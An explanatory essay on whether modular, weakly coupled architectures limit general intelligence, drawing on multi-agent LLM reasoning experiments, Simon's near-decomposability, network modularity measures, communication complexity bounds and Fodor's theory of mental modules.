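# Whether modular, weakly coupled cognitive architectures limit general intelligence

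## What do modular, weakly coupled and integrated mean?

A cognitive architecture describes the parts of a mind or intelligent machine, what each part does, and how the parts exchange information. Some architectures have many specialised parts that exchange little information, while in others nearly everything one part works out is available to all the rest. Brains, computer programs, firms and teams of AI systems fall at various points between these extremes. The question is whether the first kind of architecture limits general intelligence, roughly the ability to do well at many different tasks.

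For example, a committee of four might have to choose North Hill, East Town or West City as a shelter in a disaster. The members sit apart and pass notes. All four know the same seven facts, which favour the two towns. A bridge leads to West City, where the hotels have supplies; a tunnel leads to East Town, where volunteers are waiting; North Hill has a driveway, walking trails under a mudslide, and a school without privacy. Each member also knows one fact that the others don't: the river's level is just below the bridge, a dam upstream will release water in a minute, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a massive fire blocks the truck. A single person who holds all eleven facts in mind can work out that the bridge will flood and the tunnel is impassable, which leaves the driveway up North Hill, but no committee member can work this out alone.

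In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave groups of people three puzzles of this kind to discuss. People who had every fact from the start chose correctly 60.4% of the time. With the facts divided, 12.5% of choices were correct before discussion and 38.5% after it. Groups of AI agents, all running the language model GPT-4.1 and exchanging messages, improved from 0.8% to 23.3% with the facts divided, compared with 73.3% when they had full information. Researchers have long seen this result in human groups. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts that everyone has than on facts that only one member has.

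Li and colleagues found that the agents could combine the facts once someone had stated them, but the agents failed to ask what the others might know. The size of the note was not the obstacle, since four short facts would fit on one.

That failure is a reason to distinguish several terms. A module is a part of a system whose elements interact more with one another than with the rest. Coupling is the influence that parts have on one another while the system runs. Bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry, per second or per step, and a system is weakly coupled when the channels between its parts carry far less information than the parts hold. Integration is the degree to which information held in one part is available to the others. Bandwidth limits integration but doesn't guarantee it. The committee had enough bandwidth to share every fact and could still decide without them.

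### Three properties under one word

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) remark that modularity is like beauty in that people agree it matters but cannot say exactly what it is. The word is hard to define partly because it covers three properties. The first is specialisation, the degree to which a part serves one kind of task or input. The second is having narrow channels between the parts. The third is that the parts learned or evolved separately.

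Some theorists deliberately link these properties. *Allocating structure to function* quotes the evolutionary psychologists Barrett and Kurzban, who hold that modules evolved for their effects on fitness and that their restriction to certain inputs is a "direct and inseparable result" of this. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also described mental modules as having restricted access to outside information. In machines, the properties do occur separately, whether or not they do in evolved minds.

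Of the features on the list, the GPT-4.1 agents had only a narrow channel. Every agent ran the same model, with the same training and skills, and differed from its neighbours by a single clue.

Specialisation can also arise without separating the parts of a network. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a method in which groups of neurons inside one network compete for inputs during training. The groups come to respond to particular classes of input, and accuracy stays close to that of an ordinary network, without cutting the links between groups or training them separately. According to the same paper, forcing the connections into separate blocks lowered accuracy, and the blocks acquired no meaningful roles. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a related case in a recurrent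 network, whose neurons feed back on each other over time. Training pushed two groups of neurons to carry as little information in common as possible, and the groups took on different functions before the network's structure separated.

DiLoCo, a method for training a language model across clusters of computers with poor connections between them, uses separate training but lacks the other two properties. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes how several replicas of the model train independently for a set number of steps and then synchronise. The replicas all pursue the same objective, typically predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), on different portions of the same data (*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, 2026), so they do not divide the work by kind. The channel between replicas is narrow during training,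 but the result is a single model with no narrow channel inside it.

Two of the properties can also occur together without the third. FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a design in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *FlexOlmo* (2025) describes a set-up in which each data owner takes a shared starting model and trains an expert on 50 billion tokens of its own data. The experts are therefore specialised and have largely separate histories. Once joined, however, they work within the same layers and feed a common internal representation 4,096 numbers wide, rather than exchanging short messages. Separately trained experts perform worse together if they are not taught to coordinate. When the developers left out that training, the average score of a smaller version on 24 tasks fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

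### Near-decomposability

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the classic definition of weak coupling. A system is decomposable if its subsystems do not affect each other at all, as with the molecules of a very thin gas. It is nearly decomposable if the interactions between subsystems are weak but not negligible. Simon concludes that each subsystem in a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run.

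His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have about the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. A square table can show the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with cubicles of the same room listed side by side. The large numbers form blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number, epsilon. Near-decomposability is a matter of degree, because how many real systems qualify depends on how small epsilon must be.

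The word "aggregate" matters most here. Once a room's temperature has settled, a single thermometer reading is enough to work out the room's effect on the rest of the building. Weak coupling does little harm when the rest of a system needs only a short summary of each part. Simon thought this condition was common, and he used a parable of two watchmakers to argue that such systems also evolve faster. He suggested that departments in an organisation work much like the rooms, because most people communicate with a limited number of colleagues. He allowed for exceptions, such as consumption, which has strong links to most of the other subsystems in an economy.

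Summaries fail in the shelter puzzle. Each member's honest summary of the evidence would be a vote for one of the towns, and the four votes together would give the wrong answer. This is because a vote leaves out the detail that matters, which looks irrelevant until it is combined with another detail.

Simon's notion also differs from bandwidth, because his table records how strongly one part affects another rather than how much information passes between them. A fire alarm, for example, carries one bit but empties the building. Parts that exchange almost no information may therefore still strongly influence each other's behaviour, so a design can have low bandwidth between its parts without being nearly decomposable in Simon's sense.

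### Measuring modularity in a network

For a system that one can draw as nodes and links, the usual measure of modularity is Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. One first divides the nodes into groups. Then

Q = sum over groups of [L/m − (d/2m)²],

where L is the number of links inside a group, d is the summed degree of its nodes (the degree of a node is the number of links it has), and m is the number of links in the whole network. The term L/m is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The squared term is the share one would expect by chance: the group owns d of the 2m link-ends, so a link placed at random has both ends in the group with probability (d/2m)². A positive Q means more links inside the groups than chance would put there.

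Take two groups of four nodes. Within each group every node has a link to every other, which makes six links per group, and one further link joins the groups. Then m = 13, L = 6 and d = 13 for each group, so

Q = 2 × [6/13 − (13/26)²] = 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42.

Now add the remaining cross-links, so that all sixteen are present. There are 28 links, each group still has six inside, and d = 28:

Q = 2 × [6/28 − (28/56)²] = 0.43 − 0.50 = −0.07.

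The result is slightly below zero because every node is now linked to three nodes in its own group and four in the other. Removing all links between the groups would give 0.50, the maximum for two equal groups.

A second measure describes single nodes. The participation coefficient, which Guimerà and Amaral, in *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks*, used to classify the roles of nodes, is

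P = 1 − sum over groups of (share of the node's links that go to that group)².

A node that carries the single bridge has three links inside its group and one outside, so P = 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. Its three neighbours inside the group have no outside links and score 0. With all sixteen cross-links in place, every node scores 0.49. High scores therefore mark the few nodes through which the modules of a weakly coupled network communicate. In the metabolic networks of twelve organisms, Guimerà and Amaral found that about 80% of nodes had links only within their own module. Nodes with few links that bridged modules were better preserved through evolution than nodes with many links inside one module, possibly because nothing else could replace the bridges.

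Q values need careful interpretation. They usually run from about 0.3 to 0.7 in networks with clear groups, but the highest attainable value tends to rise with network size, so *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns against comparing networks of very different sizes. Even random networks can score high. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a search for the grouping with the highest Q may also overlook small, obvious modules. In scans of 309 adults, Hilger, Ekman and colleagues (2017) found an average Q of 0.37, reported in *Intelligence is associated with the modular structure of intrinsic brain networks*. This can't be meaningfully compared with the 0.42 of the eight-node toy network, because the brain networks had 5,411 nodes and each link was a strong correlation between the activity of two places, not a nerve fibre or a measure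 of bandwidth.

A high Q does not show that the parts do different jobs, either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested this with two small networks of 25 neurons each. Each network saw one handwritten digit, and the pair had to output one digit or the other depending on whether the two were both odd or both even. Each half could read its own digit and send across a single bit, odd or even. They varied the number of links between the halves and measured specialisation in three ways, for instance by disabling one half and testing which digit the system could no longer read. Even with Q above 0.4, which meant fewer than about 11% of the possible cross-links, the halves specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only near the maximum Q of 0.5. It also varied over time, and dropped as soon as the halves communicated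 at high bandwidth. These are toy networks, and Béna and Goodman concede that a harder task may bring out specialisation that this one hides, but inferring specialised functions from sparse wiring still requires a further argument.

### General intelligence and g

General intelligence is the ability to perform well on many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. This definition applies to a person, a program or a committee. Hilger and colleagues describe general intelligence in people more narrowly, as a general mental capability that involves reasoning, thinking abstractly and learning quickly from experience, and measure it with an IQ test.

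People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlations, yields a general factor, called g, behind this pattern. It strongly predicts educational success, achievement at work, health and mortality. The existence of g doesn't necessarily mean that the brain has a central processor that every task uses.

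The correlations alone do not justify that step, because they describe how people differ. Houses with larger kitchens tend to have larger bedrooms because wealthier people can afford more of both, but that does not mean the kitchen and bedrooms share a wall. Conversely, a component that worked identically in everyone would not show up in g, however much each mind relied on it.

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether the pattern across people also appears within a single person, so that someone's good days on one task are also good days on the others. In the study, 101 adults aged 20 to 31 performed nine tasks of perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory on about 100 days over six months. On an index that reaches 3 when all nine tasks share one factor equally, the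 value was 2.93 for differences between people and 2.08 for day-to-day variation within people. The within-person value fell to 1.06 after the researchers removed long-term trends such as practice effects. With those trends removed, the correlations between people predicted an individual's ups and downs no better than that person's own average did for almost all tasks.

Daily fluctuations also don't show how the parts of a mind are connected. A change in motivation could affect several separate modules at once, and a shared resource that never varied would not show up in the fluctuations. Working memory also remained central to the common factor both between and within people, which is at least compatible with some shared process. The study therefore leaves open how integrated a mind is, but it shows that we can't infer the answer from g. For a single machine, g can't even be computed, because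 that requires a population of systems to compare.

### Three senses of "limit"

If a weakly coupled system does worse than an integrated one on some test, the claim that its architecture limits its intelligence could mean any of three things.

The claim that weakly coupled architectures limit general intelligence could mean that no such system can get beyond a certain level, however large its parts and however long their training. Establishing this requires a theoretical argument, because even after many failures the next design might succeed. One weakly coupled system above the supposed level would refute it. The claim also needs to specify how long the system has to respond. A channel of ten bits per second takes about 28 hours to deliver a million bits, which is fine for a system that can wait but too slow for one that must answer within a second.

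A limit could mean that a weakly coupled design scores lower than an integrated one when both have the same computing power, training data, energy or time, though it might catch up with more resources. The difficulty is deciding which resource to hold equal. For example, four people who finish a job in one hour earn the same total wages as one worker who takes four hours at the same hourly rate, but they finish three hours sooner.

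It could also mean a different profile of strengths. Four specialists who divide an exam in medicine, law, tax and engineering among themselves will probably beat one generalist, but they may lose to the generalist on the shelter puzzle. Which side is more generally intelligent then depends on how many tasks of each sort the test contains, and there is no agreed list of tasks.

The work of Li and colleagues shows how easily one sense can be mistaken for another. They expanded their puzzles into a benchmark of 65 tasks, HiddenBench, and ran it on 15 language models. Groups of agents with divided information reached 30.1% accuracy, against 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. A simple set of rules for structuring the discussion substantially improved the groups' results, so the architecture alone had not set a ceiling at their original level. The resources were also unequal, since the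 single agent started with facts that the group had to collect. The benchmark can't establish a profile of strengths either, because it can expose what groups do badly but can't register what they do well. Nearly all its tasks came from an automatic filter that kept only those that agents mostly failed with their own share of the facts and mostly solved with all of them.

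## What does a system gain and lose when it is divided into weakly coupled parts?

The classic argument for division is about how complicated things come to exist at all. Simon made it with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by customers phoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

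Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a 1,000-part watch without interruption with probability 0.99^1000, about 0.00004, or once in roughly 23,000 attempts. Hora finishes a ten-part subassembly without interruption with probability 0.99^10, about 0.90. He needs 111 assemblies for each watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but he rarely has to redo one.

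Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The figure is too high by a factor of two, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains to engineering students at MIT. Adding the last of k parts takes 1/0.99 tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker has to put together the other k − 1 parts. Working upwards from the first part, the expected number of steps comes to

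steps = (1/0.99^k − 1) / 0.01.

For k = 1,000, this gives 2,316,257 steps. For k = 10, it gives about 10.6 steps, so Hora's 111 assemblies take 1,174 steps, and he works 1,973 times as fast as Tempus. Simon used the work lost per interruption when he should have used the work lost per finished assembly.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With a 0.1% chance of interruption, the same formula gives 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long. If the phone never rings, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 steps against 1,110, because joining subassemblies is extra work. The parable is about how easily a complex design can be reached, not how well the design works afterwards. The finished watches are equally complex, and nothing in the story suggests that Hora's keep better time.

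Simon applied the story to evolution. He argued that if stable intermediate forms exist at every level, assembly time grows with the number of levels, not the number of parts. With ten pieces per unit, a system of a million parts has only twice as many levels as a system of a thousand. He warned against taking the numbers seriously because he had assumed that the risk of falling apart is the same at every step, which he thought probably understated the benefit of hierarchy.

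Dividing a system can also reduce the communication its parts need. Saltzer gives the example of names for computers on the internet, where the stability of subassemblies is irrelevant. A central body assigns the ending for universities to one organisation, which assigns a smaller range of names to MIT, which assigns part of that range to a laboratory. Someone in the laboratory can then call a machine "ginger" without asking anyone outside, and know that no other computer in the world has the same full name. This works because the system is designed so that one laboratory's choice of names doesn't affect another's.

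### Where modules come from

Evolution can't plan subassemblies as Hora did. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) proposed that modules arise when an environment keeps changing its overall goal while the subproblems stay the same. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) describes this as the leading hypothesis and reuses one of the 2005 paper's test problems, an artificial retina with eight pixels. A pattern that counts as an object may appear on the left half, the right half, both or neither. In one environment, a network has to report whether both halves contain an object, and in the other, whether at least one does.

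When the goal changes, a network with a separate detector for each half of the input can adapt by changing only the part that combines the two results, while a network without this separation may need changes throughout. In the simulations, networks evolved under changing goals became modular and adapted quickly, whereas those evolved under a fixed goal were non-modular and adapted more slowly. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later showed the same effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly.

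Changing goals do not always have this effect. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports simulations in which gene networks faced alternating goals in a contest between hosts and parasites. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest. It is also unclear how often natural environments change in the required way. Clune and colleagues therefore tested a simpler explanation for modularity, which is that connections have drawbacks. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a long one delays the signal.

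Populations of 1,000 small networks evolved for 25,000 generations on the retina problem, with a fixed goal. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In the other, a quarter of selection decisions also favoured networks with shorter connections. Each condition had 50 runs. Median modularity (Q) was 0.42 when selection favoured shorter connections and 0.18 when it did not. The inputs from the left and right halves of the retina fell into separate modules in 56% of the runs that favoured shorter connections and in none of the others.

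The networks that evolved under the penalty also performed better. The median run with the penalty ended with a perfect network, while the median run without it ended at 98% correct. The researchers then took perfect networks from both conditions and switched the goal from "both halves" to "at least one half". The networks that had evolved under the penalty needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. When the goal was switched in the opposite direction, they needed 12 generations, compared with about 222 for the others.

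Non-modular networks could also do the task. Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, and they found perfect networks across the whole range, including some with high connection costs and hardly any modules. But evolution found perfect networks more easily when connections carried a cost, taking 110 runs to collect 50 of them for the first goal, compared with 320 runs without the cost. Clune and colleagues also mention the common view that the best possible non-modular design usually beats the best possible modular one. This disadvantage of modularity is the same sort of overhead as Hora's 110 extra steps, and it matters only to a designer who can find the best possible design.

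*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result from modules to modules within modules. Networks evolved with a connection cost became both modular and hierarchical, performed better and adapted faster than networks evolved without one, which did not become hierarchical even when the task was. Hierarchy helped networks adapt even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

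### If wiring is cheap

Long connections take more resources than short ones in an animal's brain, but not necessarily in a neural network simulated on a computer chip. If brains have modules largely because they save on wiring, then the modularity of brains is weak evidence that intelligence requires it. Clune and colleagues found that penalizing connections raised modularity even on a version of the retina task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, although it rose less than on the divisible version. Pressure to reduce connections can therefore produce modules by itself, even when the task gives no reason to have them.

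Even a machine that can add connections easily may benefit from modules. In these simulations, networks selected for performance alone tended to remain non-modular, and were harder to perfect and slower to adapt. A designer might therefore add an artificial penalty for connections to guide the search. Experiments are needed to determine how far this applies to networks that learn by adjusting all their connections to reduce error, instead of by random mutation. Connections are also easy to add only over short distances. Between computer clusters, bandwidth is scarce enough to make methods like DiLoCo worthwhile.

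Fast adaptation also depends on whether the new goal suits the existing division. The evolved networks adjusted in three generations because the new goal reused both of the old detectors. If it had depended on comparing individual pixels on the left with pixels on the right, the old boundary would have been in the wrong place. Saltzer lists this problem among the arguments against hierarchical design and notes that Simon's paper omits them. A hierarchy may be hard to adapt to different circumstances, may need more components, and may rule out a function that someone later wants. There may also be thousands of plausible ways to divide a system, and most of them may be wrong.

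Simon expected the connections that cut across such divisions to be weak enough to treat as a small correction. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, calls this assumption a little optimistic. He argues that the cross-connections are nonlinear, so their effects are difficult to predict in any general way. For some tasks, however, researchers can calculate how much information the parts of a system must exchange.

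### How much must separate parts exchange?

Andrew Yao introduced the study of communication complexity in 1979, in *Some complexity questions related to distributive computing*. In its basic form, two parts each hold a list of n bits and have to answer a question about both lists. The theory counts the bits they exchange in the worst case and allows each part unlimited computation, so a lower bound on the exchange holds however intelligent the parts are. One part can always send its entire list to the other, which sets a simple upper bound, and the main question is whether a much shorter exchange would be enough.

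Suppose two parts of a system each hold a list of a million bits and must determine whether the lists are identical. If they must never make a mistake, they need to exchange about a million bits. With fewer, there would be two different lists, x and y, for which the parts exchange the same messages when both hold x as when both hold y. They would then also exchange those messages when one holds x and the other holds y, and would wrongly conclude that their lists match.

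If a tiny chance of error is allowed, the two parts can check whether their lists are identical by sending far fewer bits. They use the same random coin flips to select about half of the positions. Each part counts the ones in those positions, and the first sends a single bit to report whether its count is odd or even. The second compares that bit with its own result. The results always match if the lists are identical, but disagree half the time if the lists differ anywhere. After 20 rounds with fresh coin flips, the first part has sent 20 bits, and the chance of missing a difference is less than one in a million.

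The parts can do almost as well without shared coin flips. The first part treats its list as the coefficients of a polynomial, picks a random number below a prime slightly larger than a trillion, evaluates the polynomial at that number, and takes the remainder after dividing by the prime. It sends the random number and the remainder, which take 40 bits each. Two different polynomials of this length agree at fewer than a million of the trillion possible points, so the chance that different lists give the same remainder is again below one in a million.

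Now suppose that each list marks the members of a set, and the parts must determine whether the two sets share a member. For example, two people with diaries of a million time slots might want to know whether any slot is free for both. Randomness is little help here. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved, and Razborov later proved more simply, that for lists of length n the parts must exchange at least some fixed fraction of n bits, even if they may give the wrong answer a third of the time.

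The short check works for identical lists because a difference anywhere usually changes its result. Two diaries will differ in many places whether or not they share a free slot, so detecting a difference does not show whether they share one. A single shared slot could be anywhere, and neither part's own list shows which of its free slots are also free in the other. Over a channel of ten bits per second, comparing the lists for equality takes two seconds, while searching the diaries for a common slot can take many hours.

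These bounds apply to the hardest pairs of lists. If a quarter of all slots suit both people, comparing 20 random slots has a 99.7% chance of finding one. The amount of communication needed also depends on the precision required. If the parts hold two lists of a million bits, comparing 10,000 random positions usually gives the share that differ to within one percentage point, but getting within a tenth of a percentage point this way takes about a million comparisons. That smaller margin is 1,000 positions, or √n for lists of n bits, and when the allowed error is on that order, no method does fundamentally better than sending the whole list.

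The order in which the parts send messages can matter as much. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) discusses a lookup task in which one part holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and the other knows which entry it needs. If only the part with the table can send messages, it must send on the order of K bits. If the other part can first request an entry, the request takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, and the reply takes one. For a million entries, the total is 21 bits. The agents in the shelter puzzle missed this kind of saving because they did not ask for information.

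How much a system loses through weak coupling therefore depends on the task. Two parts with a narrow channel can check whether their records match by exchanging very little information, but they may need to exchange much of what they hold to find out whether the records share an item. The parts can complete any task in this framework if they have unlimited time, but with a fixed channel and a deadline, some tasks are impossible no matter how intelligent each part is.

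### When is a summary enough?

Weakly coupled parts usually send each other summaries. A basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what a summary can contain. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the source holds, and M a message that depends on Y only through C. Then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, a summary can't hold more information about the answer than its source. It may hold just as much, if whatever it leaves out has no bearing on the answer.

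Chu and Shen give examples of both extremes. In the first, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the supplier delivered. The two types are equally likely, and the task is to determine whether the order and delivery match. Whatever each agent has seen, it can honestly report only a 50% chance of a match, so one bit of uncertainty remains after both reports. Naming the connectors would remove that uncertainty. In a more detailed version of the task, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

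In their other example, sensors monitor a machine, and each has a 70% chance of being right about whether the machine is faulty. If a fault is as likely as not beforehand and three sensors all indicate one, each agent can report a 70% probability. The odds from each report are 7 to 3, and multiplying the three gives 343 to 27, or a probability of about 93%. This is exactly what someone with all three raw readings would calculate. Nothing is lost because the sensors' errors are independent of each other once the machine's true state is given. (If the agents had also seen some evidence in common, they would have to correct for counting it more than once.)

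The two examples make Simon's condition about aggregates more precise. A short summary is harmless when each part contributes an independent piece of evidence about the answer, but it can be worthless when the answer depends on how the pieces fit together, as in the connector example and the shelter puzzle.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses the data processing inequality to argue for integration. If one agent has the full context and the members of a team work only from messages derived from that context, the single agent can do at least as well as the team, because it could produce the same messages itself and follow the team's rule for turning them into an answer.

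The inequality alone doesn't justify the step from "can" to "will", because it concerns what an ideal reader with unlimited computing power could extract. A real reader has limited computing power, so a good summary helps by doing some of the computation in advance. For example, the product of two 300-digit primes contains complete information about both, since no other pair of primes has the same product. A message stating the smaller prime contains no more information than the product, but it is far more useful, because no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the prime from the product in a reasonable time.

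Real systems can struggle to use even simple sources. In one of Chu and Shen's tests, a language model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form and found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases. With the same information and eight times the reasoning allowance, it found all 25. The argument for the single agent also assumes that one agent can hold everything the team holds. That assumption fails when the material is too long for one agent to take in.

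### Bounds for teams of transformers

Communication complexity counts the messages between parts but ignores the time each part spends computing. In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) count both. Their agents are transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. The agents divide an input of length N equally, and at each step an agent can write one token of its own reasoning, send one token or receive one. The total number of steps across all agents measures the work done, and the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence measures the time it takes.

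Their most general result is that dividing a task among agents never saves more than a constant factor of total work. A single agent can carry out any team's procedure in about the same total number of steps by taking each member's role in turn. This argument is close to the one from the data processing inequality, but it also includes the steps needed to imitate the team. Any gain from a team must therefore come from working in parallel or from handling an input too long for one agent.

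A second theorem limits the gain in speed. If a team can solve a task with a fixed number of messages, regardless of the input's length or the number of agents, then a single agent can already solve it in a fixed number of steps. Adding agents to such a task lets the team cover more material but can't make it fundamentally faster. Any substantial gain in speed requires communication that grows with the task.

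Rizvi-Martel and colleagues show that tasks fall into three groups under these rules. Looking up a fact is the easiest to divide. Each agent searches its own portion of the input, and the one that finds the fact reports it, so a longer input doesn't require more time or more messages.

Dividing the work of tracking a changing state among several agents saves time but requires more communication. For example, a single agent needs on the order of a million steps to work out whether a string of a million bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A thousand agents can each take a thousand bits and then combine their results in pairs over about ten more rounds. Ignoring constant factors, this takes roughly 1,010 steps and a thousand messages. For N bits and w agents, the time needed is on the order of N/w + log w. No method can take less than order N/w time or use fewer than order w messages.

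Following a chain of facts can be the worst case for a team of agents. To find the boss of George's friend, the team must first find out who the friend is. If the facts in a chain of k links are scattered among the agents, the agents need on the order of k messages and about as many rounds, and adding more agents does not reduce the number of rounds. The team can hold more facts than a single agent, but it has to communicate at every link to use them.

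On some tasks, agents that vote without exchanging intermediate results do far worse than agents that share them. Suppose that on the odd-or-even task, every agent reads the whole string, reasons for a number of steps proportional to log N, and casts one vote. The number of agents needed for a correct majority then grows faster than any power of N. If the agents can pass partial results to each other, N agents are enough in the same amount of time.

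The theorems concern simplified transformers, in which each attention head (the component that fetches information from elsewhere in the text) looks at exactly one position at a time. They show that suitable transformers exist, but training may not produce them. The single agent that imitates a team must also fit the whole team's work into its context, which has a fixed limit in real models. The results also depend on the type of agent. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues note that recurrent networks, which read an input in sequence and carry a running memory, would be worse at lookup but might track a changing state more efficiently.

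Communication bounds apply even to a single transformer. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) restates a result by Chen and colleagues about a chained lookup, in which each answer determines where to look next. If a transformer with L layers can solve this task, then L + 2 separate players can solve it in L rounds of messages with a bandwidth of 2Hdp bits. Here H is the number of attention heads, d is how many numbers each head handles, and p is the number of bits per number. So if the players provably need more bandwidth than this, the transformer is too narrow for the task.

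For a model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the formula gives a bandwidth of 131,072 bits. Language-model agents usually write to each other in tokens, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

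## How modular is the human mind, and what joins its parts?

The human mind is the most general intelligence that anyone has studied closely, so its design is evidence about whether weak coupling limits general intelligence. If people think with specialised parts joined by narrow channels, such designs can reach at least human-level general intelligence. If the parts instead share nearly everything, the human example doesn't show that weakly coupled designs can get that far.

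### Fodor's modules

Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, took a position between these two, arguing that the systems for perception and language are modules but the systems that decide what to believe and do are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that he thought typical of a module. For example, a module deals with one kind of subject matter, runs automatically, and usually finishes within half a second.

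The most important feature of a module is informational encapsulation. A module can use only its current input and its own store of information, not the person's other knowledge. The Müller-Lyer illusion is the standard example. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point outwards on one line and inwards on the other. Someone who has measured both lines still sees one as longer, because the visual system does not use the measurement.

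Encapsulation restricts what gets into a module, and another of the nine features restricts what gets out. A listener knows what a sentence means but can't report the steps by which the brain analysed its sounds and grammar. Little information passes in either direction compared with what the module holds. This helps explain why modules are fast, since they have less information to search. People can repeat speech aloud about a quarter of a second behind the speaker, a delay of roughly one syllable. In a test that Fodor cites, participants matched pictures to descriptions with 96% accuracy when each picture was visible for 167 milliseconds.

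Fodor argued that central thought can't work this way because any belief may be relevant to any other. Someone who hears a noise downstairs may need to remember that a guest is staying, that the cat can open doors, or that the forecast mentioned wind. People also prefer explanations that are simple and fit what they already believe. Simplicity here is a property of a whole set of beliefs, so a system with access only to its own small store of information can't measure it. Fodor concluded that the more a mental process draws on everything a person knows, the less anyone understands it.

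He also discussed the idea that built-in constraints limit which problems humans can solve, and he distinguished it from modularity. A mind could have such limits without having modules.

Even perception may not be fully encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaker say "ga" while hearing "ba" report hearing "da". Fodor's defenders can reply that a single speech module uses both sight and sound. That reply is less convincing for another illusion, in which people see one flash, hear two beeps and report two flashes, because no obvious specialised system handles both flashes and beeps. The rest of a sentence can also change which word people hear. If a cough replaces the sound before "eel", listeners hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in a sentence about an orange.

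Other apparent influences on perception may act on judgment instead. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light one. In a follow-up, the effect did not appear when participants were told to go only by how far away the target looked. Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion differs between cultures, which suggests that childhood experience shapes the visual system, but adults still see the illusion after learning that the lines are equal. The evidence fits a perceptual system that is hard for beliefs to influence, but still open to some influence from them and from the other senses.

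### Massive modularity

Some psychologists think, contrary to Fodor, that central thought is modular too. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish between dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, and improvisational intelligence, which finds solutions to new ones. A desert ant uses dedicated intelligence when, after wandering far in search of food, it walks straight home by combining the directions and distances of its outward journey. Cosmides and Tooby believe that people have many dedicated programs, for tasks such as acquiring grammar, avoiding bad food and choosing a mate.

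Cosmides and Tooby argue in *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence* that a mind that links more circuits can solve a broader range of problems, because each circuit solves one type of problem. Their case draws on the psychologist William James, who suggested in 1890 that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts.

More specialised programs would widen the range of problems a mind is ready for, but it is less clear that they would help with chess or tax law, which our ancestors never faced. Cosmides and Tooby accept that a specialised program can't improvise by itself, and they call improvisation a profound puzzle. They tentatively explain it by a growing bundle of specialised programs, together with mechanisms that control how information from one program may affect another. Those mechanisms couple the programs, and improvisation depends on them as much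 as on the number of programs.

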